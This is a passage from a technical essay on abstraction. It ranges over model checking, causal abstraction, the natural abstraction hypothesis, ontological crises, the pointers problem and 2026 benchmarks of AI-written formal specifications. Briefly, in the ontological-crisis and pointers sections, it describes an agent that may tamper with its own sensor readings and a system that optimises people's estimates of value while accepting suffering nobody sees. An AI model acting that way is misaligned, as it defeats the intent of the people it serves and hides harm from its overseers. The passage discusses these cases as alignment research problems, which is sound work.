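2. It tries to reproduce this run in the real program. If it succeeded, it would have found a real bug. Here it fails, because the user would have to be not saving at the first test and saving at the second.
3. It adds the detail that rules out the false run, namely whether the user is saving.
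4. It searches again. The new model has only two kinds of run, one that locks and unlocks the file and one that does neither, so the program is correct.

The model still omits what the program does between the two tests, however complicated that is. Clarke and colleagues tried their method on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit. Such a circuit can have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, far too many to examine one by one. The process must end for a finite system, but in the worst case the final model is as large as the original.

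### Which properties carry over

A sound model of this kind is an over-approximation, so whatever is true of every run in the model is true of every real run. But if the model contains a run with some feature, the real system may be unable to take that run. The labels in this table come from a standard logic for describing runs.

| Property | Example | If it holds in the model | If it fails in the model |
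|---|---|---|---|
| AG*p*: on every run, *p* is always true | The program never divides by zero | It holds in the real system | Possibly a false alarm |
| AF*p*: every run reaches a state where *p* is true | The program always finishes | It holds in the real system | Possibly a false alarm |
| EF*p*: some run reaches a state where *p* is true | The user can reach the save screen | Nothing follows | It fails in the real system |
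| AG EF*p*: from every reachable state, some run reaches *p* | The user can always get back to the menu | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

The second row is often harder to use than the first, because merging states tends to create loops. If "three items left" and "two items left" are merged, the model has a run that stays in the merged state forever, even though the real program would finish.

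The usual form of counterexample-guided refinement handles only properties of every run, as Grumberg (2010) explains in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*. To show that some run exists, engineers need a model that includes only steps the real system can take. Three-valued methods combine both kinds of model and return "true", "false" or "unknown". A "true" or "false" also holds for the real system, even for the last two rows of the table. *Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement* refines the model only to remove an "unknown". Grumberg concludes that the added power is worth the extra effort. Some security properties instead compare several runs, and refinement can destroy these properties.

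### Acting on a merged variable

In a decision process, the detailed and merged models use the same list of actions. Outside such models, people often describe actions in coarse terms too, such as "lower the patient's total cholesterol". This creates a new way to fail, because several detailed actions may fit the same description.

Spirtes and Scheines give an example with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Blood contains two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A fifth of people have high HDL and, independently, two fifths have high LDL.

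| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

A health service that measures only total cholesterol can still forecast heart disease correctly. About 61% of people with a medium total will have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. But that figure is wrong for a patient whose total is raised from low to medium by a drug. The patient's risk falls from 40% to 10% if the drug raises HDL, and doubles to 80% if it raises LDL.

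Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial of one drug would not expose the problem, because it would produce one number and no sign that reaching the same total another way would give a different result. They think a better answer is the whole range from 10% to 80%, or "can't tell". *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case in medicine, where some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease and others found the opposite.

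Rubenstein and colleagues turn this into a definition. In their models, an equation determines each variable from others and from chance. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. To relate a detailed model to a coarse one, they use two maps. The map τ takes each detailed state to a coarse state, and the map ω takes each detailed intervention to a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

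τ(P_detailed after *i*) = P_coarse after ω(*i*).

P is the probability of each outcome. The left side gives the probabilities from acting on the detailed system and then abstracting the result, and these must equal the probabilities on the right, which come from abstracting the action and then carrying it out in the coarse model. The map ω must also preserve order, so that if one detailed intervention adds to another, the same is true of their coarse versions.

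In the cholesterol example, the left side of the equation gives a medium total after either drug, with a 10% risk after the first and an 80% risk after the second. But ω maps both drugs to the same coarse intervention, "set the total to medium", for which the coarse model has only one probability. That probability can't equal both 10% and 80%, so the equation fails for at least one drug.

Under this definition, the coarse model is exact if every patient has low HDL and every available drug changes only LDL, because total cholesterol then determines the LDL level. It stops being exact as soon as someone invents a drug that raises HDL. The total is also good enough if the two kinds of cholesterol have the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider a version in which the risk of heart disease is 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium total however it comes about, and 80% for a high total. The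 total then works for heart disease but still fails for another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone and whose probability at a medium total is either 20% or 90%.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar result for averages in linear models. If several causes affect several outcomes, the average cause predicts the average outcome as long as a unit of each cause has the same total effect, summed over the outcomes. For example, a gardener waters two flower beds from two taps. One tap's water splits evenly between the beds, while 90% of the other's goes to the first bed. She can predict the average amount of water per bed from the average flow, because every litre reaches one bed or the other. If half the water from the second tap leaks away, she also needs to know how much comes from each tap. When there is only one outcome, such as heart disease, a unit of each cause must have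 the same effect on it. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because their effects on heart disease differ.

An intervention on total cholesterol is definite only if it specifies how the components change. The total also includes a third kind, VLDL, and *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows that setting the total to a new value contradicts the other equations unless at least one component also changes. Suppose a patient has 50 units of HDL, 30 of VLDL and 120 of LDL, 200 in all. "Set the total to 170 by changing LDL" is a definite instruction, which leaves LDL at 90. A description in terms of the total alone can't express this instruction, because it doesn't mention LDL. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there may be no adequate causal graph for the total. In its example, the total and heart disease are correlated, but an arrow in either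 direction gives wrong predictions about interventions.

### How strict the definition should be

Exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) take two unrelated models, permit no intervention except doing nothing, and give a single situation in each model a probability of 1. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, but only because there is almost nothing to check. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another example, in which a coarse model still passes after losing one of its causal links.

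Beckers and Halpern therefore add requirements one at a time. The agreement must hold for every probability distribution over the detailed situations. The map between states must determine the map between interventions, so nobody can choose the second map to hide a difference. In a "strong" abstraction, every possible coarse intervention must also correspond to a detailed intervention. In a "constructive" abstraction, each coarse variable must summarise a separate group of detailed variables.

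They give the example of a vote by 99 people in three groups, whom a campaign tries to influence with two advertisements. Members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model records only the number of votes in favour in each group and who won. It correctly predicts the effect of running an advertisement. It cannot represent changing only the third voter's vote, so it cannot help someone who plans to bribe that voter.

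Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice, but it excludes some sensible descriptions. A physicist may describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, speed and height. Both energies depend on the mass, so the detailed variables cannot be divided into separate groups, one for each energy. Changing only the mass has no definite counterpart in terms of energy, because its effect depends on the speed and height. The description still works if interventions are limited to those that set all three quantities together. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture cannot hold without such conditions.

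*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the stricter definitions to coarse models that are only roughly right. This matters in practice, including for explanations of neural networks, because two models of a complicated system rarely agree exactly.

The cholesterol example is a simplification. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* describes a large study by Voight and colleagues, who used inherited differences in cholesterol as a natural experiment and concluded that HDL cholesterol does not itself affect heart attack risk. According to *CANHEART*, a genetic increase of one standard deviation in LDL roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack, while the same increase in HDL had no clear effect. The question is still open, and another genetic study, *Elucidating the causal role of age of menarche, adiposity, lipid fractions*, treats HDL as protective. Either way, total cholesterol is a bad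 variable to act on because it combines a harmful component with one that is either protective or neutral.

LDL cholesterol may be too coarse a measure as well. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* (Cozma, Lighezan and colleagues, 2026) reviews genetic evidence on inherited cholesterol disorders and concludes that the risk depends on the particles that carry the cholesterol, which doctors can count by measuring a protein called ApoB. Two patients with the same LDL cholesterol can have different risks because they have different numbers of particles.

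## Whether good abstractions exist independently of the question asked

The move from total cholesterol to LDL, and then to a count of particles, may be bringing doctors closer to a variable that anyone who studied the body for long enough would settle on. Or each measure may suit some purposes, and counting particles happens to suit the prevention of heart attacks. If some abstractions are good whatever the question, people and AI systems may come to share a vocabulary in which people can state goals. Otherwise, someone has to check for each purpose that the vocabulary is good enough.

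### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, holds a version of the first view. He says in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant "far away". *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a sled, whose speed can be predicted from a short summary even though it contains a huge number of molecules. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds, including AI systems, converge on roughly the same ones.

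*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of the idea, explains why different minds might converge on the same abstractions. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs moves, because noise wipes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. Any other animal the cat chased would need the same summary.

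Language also provides some evidence. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it.

### What two batches of coin flips have in common

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations, although nobody observes it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

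- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the average uncertainty that remains, in bits.

As an invented example, suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice picks a coin and flips it ten times in the morning and ten times in the afternoon. A morning of heads makes an afternoon of heads more likely, but the kind of coin fully explains this relation. Either batch also nearly always reveals the kind. Alice starts with one bit of uncertainty about it, and ten flips reduce that to about 0.003 bits on average.

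| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | Holds | Very nearly holds |
| The kind of coin and the year stamped on it | Holds | Fails, because flips don't reveal the year |
| No information at all | Fails, because the batches are still related | Holds |

Mediation ensures that a latent contains enough information, and redundancy keeps it from containing too much. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature (redundancy), and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk (mediation).

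Wentworth and Lorell also consider a less tidy case, a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The exact chance of heads meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, because neither batch is enough to determine it exactly. The side that came up more often nearly meets the redundancy condition, with an error of 0.058 bits that comes mostly from coins that are almost fair. But it fails the mediation condition, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that does so 95% of the time.

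A looser form of redundancy requires only that someone who has seen one batch learn nothing more about the latent from the other. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, if a latent meets the looser conditions, then another meets the strict ones, with allowance for error. The first proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The result is useful because the looser conditions are easier to test for in data.

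### Translating between two models

Suppose Bob makes the same predictions as Alice about the flips but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, Bob's latent determines Alice's. For example, if Bob's latent includes both the kind of coin and the year, he can recover Alice's by ignoring the year.

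Suppose the conditions hold exactly. By mediation, the two batches are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. By redundancy, Alice always reads the same kind of coin from both batches. Her two readings can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines the kind of coin. If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. In this example, Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

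The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole first batch or the whole second batch as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. So Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This would help people specify goals if Alice were a person and Bob an AI system. She could state a goal in terms of a natural latent and know that the system's model contained that latent, even if the system had been trained very differently. The proof requires only that her concept be redundant and that the system's latents mediate. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that researchers who interpret neural networks would have a better idea of what to look for. In the best case, human values would be natural abstractions, and alignment would mostly mean directing the system toward a concept it already had.

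The theorem doesn't show that a natural latent exists in any given case, or that an AI system will learn one. Bob might predict each flip directly from earlier flips, without any latent that explains them, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel, but they offer this only as an intuition.

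A translation may also exist without being usable. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a scrambled copy of a message contains the same information, even if nobody could unscramble it in practice.

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions, because nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with two strings of a million bits each. In one distribution the strings are random but identical, so the whole string is a natural latent. In the other they are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice is almost certain of the first distribution but gives the second a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob does the reverse. By a standard measure their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, yet their natural latents differ by a million. They would disagree sharply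 about whether the strings match, though a single look at the strings would settle it.

### A pigeon that pecks at red

On the other view, an abstraction is good enough only for a particular question, over some range of circumstances and within some tolerance for error. Philosophers reached a version of this view by asking how detailed a cause should be. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts an example that Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo prefers to say that the target's redness caused the peck, because "scarlet" is too specific and doesn't convey that she would have pecked at other reds. He calls the better cause more proportional to its effect.

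Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, treats the claim about scarlet as true, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, but incomplete, because it leaves out what happens with crimson. He also discusses a counterexample to his earlier account by the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall. The counterexample uses a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable predicts her behaviour perfectly for those two colours but gives no prediction for any other. Whether the variable is good enough depends on which targets she will see.

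Woodward argues that we can justifiably leave out details that are conditionally irrelevant. Detailed variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they can make a difference to it, but make none once the values of the coarse variables are fixed. For example, if the target is red, its exact shade makes no difference to whether Sophie pecks. Similarly, in a gas with a given temperature, pressure and volume, almost all arrangements of the molecules lead to the same large-scale behaviour. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff as saying that without this kind of irrelevance, a model of a bulldozer would have to include its quarks.

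The irrelevance of the finer detail may have rare exceptions, or hold only within a certain range. It may also fail. Woodward thinks facts about the brain probably matter to much of human behaviour even once all the psychological facts are known, so an explanation that includes both will be better than a purely psychological one. Where the irrelevance does hold, he claims only that the coarse explanation of that effect is no worse than the detailed one.

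Programmers have a blunter version of this view, which Spolsky (2002) states in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the internet protocol that makes an unreliable network look reliable by resending whatever gets lost. Programmers can usually ignore the network underneath, but a cut cable still stops the data and an overloaded network still delays it.

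*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* offers software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers as a counterexample to Spolsky's law. The software gives the same answers however the processor multiplies small numbers, but a user who cares how long a calculation takes may still notice the difference. Spolsky's law is therefore plausible if people can ask anything about the system, but an abstraction need not leak at all if they fix the question in advance, as with lumpable Markov chains.

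### Testing the claim that minds converge

Discussions of natural abstractions often conflate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions with the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the two. They think both claims are plausible but that the theorems available in 2023 gave little support to either.

Their most serious objection is that redundancy depends on how one divides up the world. They imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point. For example, the positions might be (1, 3), (3, 1), (−1, −3) or (−3, −1), with equal probability. Each position determines the other, so the description is highly redundant. But the same particles can also be described by their midpoint and the second position minus the first. The midpoint and the difference are each 2 or −2, and all four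 combinations are equally likely, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Physicists use both descriptions, and nothing in the theory determines which one is right.

A second objection is that some of the early theorems describe only the information that survives over an unlimited distance. The abstractions people care about mostly involve information that survives over intermediate distances. For example, how fast a gear turns matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Also, no theorem showed that natural abstractions are distinct from one another. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, which nobody uses as a concept.

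*Natural Latents* answers part of this. Its theorems have full proofs, tolerate errors in the two conditions, and apply to parts of the world however far apart they are. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, so the paper does not answer the objection about the two particles.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained about the lack of major experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. The best evidence has come from other researchers and is mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features, but a 2014 comparison found some features in one network and not in others. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations of a mathematical task.

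Work at MIT in 2024 suggested that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, a Swiss team re-examined that result in 2026, asking what the similarity scores meant, and found a more complex picture.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes a weaker claim that fits this evidence better. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they faced similar pressures, not because there is only one way to build a sea animal. Minds may likewise form similar abstractions when they learn in similar surroundings under similar pressures, then diverge when the design or the training changes. Someone writing a specification may therefore share a concept with today's AI systems but not with those trained next year.

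### Where the two views disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because choosing X₁ and X₂ is already a way of asking a question. Temperature is natural over two distant chunks of gas, but it doesn't help predict which way a speck of smoke will move next, because that depends on the particular molecules that hit it. In Woodward's view, people choose the effect they want to explain, but the world determines which details are irrelevant to it, so adequacy is not a matter of taste.

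The views do differ on how much the choice of question matters in practice. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes one reason it might not matter much, the "multitask hypothesis" that the more tasks a system has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. In the Oz example, someone who only wants to forecast nice days can merge rain and snow, but someone who also sells umbrellas and snow shovels has to separate them, as does anyone with similarly varied interests. Minds with many purposes may therefore come to draw the same distinctions, even though they draw each one to answer some question. This supports convergence, but not the stronger idea that the world makes certain abstractions better whatever anyone wants to know.

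The redundancy condition also excludes some important facts. For example, a patient may have an allergy that nothing else about her reveals. The allergy is the most important fact about her for whoever programs the drug pump, but it is not a natural latent over anything they can observe. If a concept is natural, that is a reason to expect that an AI system can represent it, but a specification written in natural concepts may still omit facts like this allergy.

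### When an agent replaces its model

Even a good vocabulary may not last, because an agent that learns will sometimes replace its whole model of the world. Its goal may then refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a way to evaluate its goal.

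One way out is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same in any model. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about its readings may tamper with them. He proposes to translate the goal instead. The agent looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, such that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. The map may be uncertain, in which case the new state *s* gets the average value of the old states *t* it might correspond to:

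U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U_old(*t*), summed over *t*

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best map his program found, rounded, and the resulting values. The last column is an addition, for an agent that had wanted to stand in the third cell.

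| Cell in the new model | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal correctly goes to the right-hand end. The agent that wanted the third cell goes to the fourth, which is correct only if its designer meant "one step from the right" rather than "two steps from the left". These were the same cell in the old corridor, so she had no reason to say which she meant, and the two models' structure doesn't determine it. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models.

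Natural latents offer some protection when an agent replaces its model. If the old concept was a natural latent, and the new model makes the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world and explains how those parts are related, the old concept must be a function of the new model's concepts. This is why the temperature of a gas should survive the change to quantum physics. But the guarantee covers only what the old model got right, and agents usually replace a model because it predicted something wrongly. In the corridor, for example, the old model predicts that three steps lead from one end to the other, and the new one predicts four.

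### Caring about what nobody sees

A goal can also lose its meaning when it passes from a person's model to an AI system's, even if neither model changes. People mostly care about latents, such as whether someone else is happy, rather than what they directly observe. Wentworth calls the difficulty of aiming an AI system at latents the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI system that learns what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he never thinks about. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one without the genocide, though he would much prefer the second.

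His answers are honest, and asking for more of them would not help unless the system had already identified the difference as worth showing him. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* concludes that a system trained only on such answers will optimise people's estimates of what they value, and so will accept suffering that nobody can see.

The reliance on redundancy is again the weak point. People and AI systems can hardly avoid having the concept of temperature, because many observations reveal the temperature of a gas. But few observations reveal a hidden atrocity or what another person privately feels, and the theorem on translation guarantees nothing about a concept that the shared observations don't determine. An AI system with a better model of the world might well infer the genocide from indirect evidence, but it would still need to have learned that the person ranking the pictures cared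 about the people in that country.

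## Whether anyone can check that a specification says what was meant

Someone who asks an AI system for verified software may, like the man who honestly ranked pictures of possible worlds, never be shown the difference she cares about. She has a requirement in mind, but the proof checker compares the program only with the specification the system writes. Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately decide whether that specification is right. Even a short request can have two meanings. "Remove the duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI system could formalise either meaning and prove a program correct for it.

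A specification is faithful if it means the same as the requirement behind it. Much of the evidence on how often AI-written specifications are faithful, and on how to check whether they are, dates from 2026.

### What "verified" can leave out

Reports on AI-written code often give only the share of programs that a verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) replace that figure with three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

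Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test set, ten times. It wrote its programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples. In Dafny, each "ensures" line states a postcondition. In a quick automatic check, only 1.9% of the accepted samples had an "ensures" line that mentioned something defined in a separate specification. On two other sets of problems, the figures were 2.7% and 2.3%.

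The likely reason is the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from an earlier system to reproduce its results. Its worked example has no postcondition and instead lists the expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these results are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Of the accepted HumanEval samples, 94.7% had no postcondition. For these, Dafny proved properties such as that the program finishes, but not that its answer is right. Most of the programs were right anyway, since 92.6% of all samples passed the benchmark's basic tests.

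Vempaty and colleagues stress that the 1.9% figure does not mean the other proofs were meaningless. For example, the postcondition that the result equals 2*x* completely specifies a program that doubles a number *x*, but it fails the check because it doesn't use anything defined elsewhere. A postcondition that uses a condition called "Correct" passes, even if the specification defines "Correct" as always true. The 94.7% figure is more informative, because without a postcondition Dafny has no claim about the answer to prove.

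To study the third question, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any program that fails the check. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. A weak specification can cause this. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns zero meets that specification and has a valid proof, but it gives the wrong answer for 5, 3, 7. Some failures may have other causes, such as errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and the figures don't separate the causes.

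Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification, because a model may write a correct program alongside it. On the second set of problems, 1,316 verified samples passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed a series of checks that included running the postcondition on right and wrong answers. This matters to anyone who reuses the specification, for example to prove that a faster version of the program is correct.

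### Running a specification on examples

*Verus-SpecGym* tests specifications directly, on 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. It applies four kinds of test to each specification. The table shows them for the simple task of finding the first position of a number *k* in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returning −1 if *k* is absent.

| The specification must | Example | Faulty specification that fails |
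|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | One that requires each number to be larger than the last |
| Reject an invalid input | The list 3, 2, 3 | One that checks only the list's length |
| Accept a right answer | −1 for *k* = 24 in the first list | One that requires *k* to be at the position returned |
| Reject a wrong answer | Position 3 for *k* = 20 in the first list | One that allows any position containing *k* |

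Tests that a specification must reject are hard to collect because an ordinary test suite contains only valid inputs and right answers. Codeforces has such tests because competitors try to break one another's programs with awkward inputs. The specification should reject any input that the site rejects as invalid. When a valid input breaks a program, the specification should reject the program's output as a wrong answer.

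The best of the six models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, and would have scored about 77% without the tests that a specification must reject. It could often solve problems it had specified wrongly, writing a correct Python program for 153 of a group of 187 such problems. It also approved 49 of 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may well do better.

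Preconditions need to be tested separately from postconditions. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every right answer in the tests and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition rejected every input the program was supposed to handle, so a proof that the program met this specification would establish nothing about its behavior on those inputs. Because the example was constructed, it shows that a common way of scoring specifications can miss this mistake, but not how often models make it.

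A computer can't run every specification. One written in Lean may require that a number with a certain property exist, without limiting how far to search for it. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore pair each postcondition with a second version that a computer can run, and prove that the two agree on every valid input. They did this for 3,037 programming problems. Attempting the proofs exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed both the tests and a review by AI judges. In 19 of these, the error was in the original postcondition, which the tests never ran.

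Experts then read 300 of the problems in full and found errors in 21. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions, so proving that the versions agreed could not have revealed them.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded models in training for writing specifications that pass the tests. A model might learn to pass the tests with the version that runs, while the other version no longer matches it. This rarely happened, as the two versions agreed in 99.2% of accepted outputs. But that figure would also include outputs where both versions contain the same misreading of the problem.

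### When the expert's version is wrong

Researchers can also compare a specification with one that an expert wrote. In the benchmark CLEVER, a model reads informal descriptions of 161 small programs, writes a specification for each in Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The model must also write each program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, no system completed every step for more than one problem.

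Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three AI agents on the CLEVER benchmark, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove an equivalence because the specifications differed, it had to argue which one was at fault. For 159 of the 161 problems, Claude wrote, over several rounds, a specification that it judged a valid reading of the description, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The references caused most of this gap. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The verdicts on Claude's specifications are less certain, because only the agent and the researchers judged them.

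In 48 of the 80 references, the mistake was a slip in writing Lean. The most common slip was writing "and" where the author meant "if". Suppose the requirement is that if a list isn't empty, the result is its largest element. A careless author might instead write that the list isn't empty and the result is its largest element. No program can meet this, because the list it is given may be empty.

Such slips can also make a proof of equivalence vacuous. CLEVER calls for a proof that a program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either one, the equivalence holds regardless of what else they require. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

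Another 13 references were sound, but their descriptions allowed a different reading, so the benchmark rejected defensible specifications. These disagreements were mostly about how a program should handle unusual inputs.

Writing a program and proving it correct did not reliably expose flawed reference specifications either, revealing only about half of them. For most of the others, the agents produced a program with a valid proof that it met the flawed specification. The audit is strong evidence that AI systems can now find mistakes in specifications that experts wrote and published, because those experts did not defend their work even though they had good reason to.

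### Translating a specification back into English

Most specifications have no reference to compare against, so the obvious approach is to ask a model whether the specification matches the requirement. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, suspected that including the requirement would bias the answer, because a model told what to expect tends to find it. In their tool, one model is therefore given only the specification and translates it into plain English. A second model is given only this translation and the requirement, and compares them.

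In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The specification defines the result as the array from position 0 up to, but not including, its last position. The first model correctly describes this as keeping everything except the last element, and the second flags that the program removes an element from the wrong end.

The tool's benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Researchers usually make faulty pairs by damaging correct ones, so a model could score well just by detecting edits. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also rewrote 1,029 specifications without changing their meaning, for example by adding a condition that is always true. A model's score is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications it accepts and the percentage of faulty ones it rejects, so guessing scores about 50.

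| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

When the translating model had access to the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, which confirmed the suspicion about expectations.

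Most of the improvement over the second row comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the tool let through more faulty statements than the single model with the list, 11.6% against 4.1%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which mistake is worse. For Dafny, suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are faulty. At the measured rates, the tool would miss five or six of them and wrongly flag about 75 of the 900 faithful ones. A person could then read about 170 specifications instead of 1,000. Missing five or six faulty ones might be acceptable for a website, but probably not for a drug pump.

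The method may matter less as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 without blind translation. With a variant of the tool in which the second model is also given the specification, it scored within a point of its result with the list alone. The benchmark is also easier than real work, because its specifications are short, its errors are deliberate, and most of the faulty statements in Isabelle and Rocq are negations of correct ones.

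### Whether the formal theorem is the paper's theorem

Mathematicians now face the same question about theorems. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean for mathematics, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful because it checks only the grammar at that stage.

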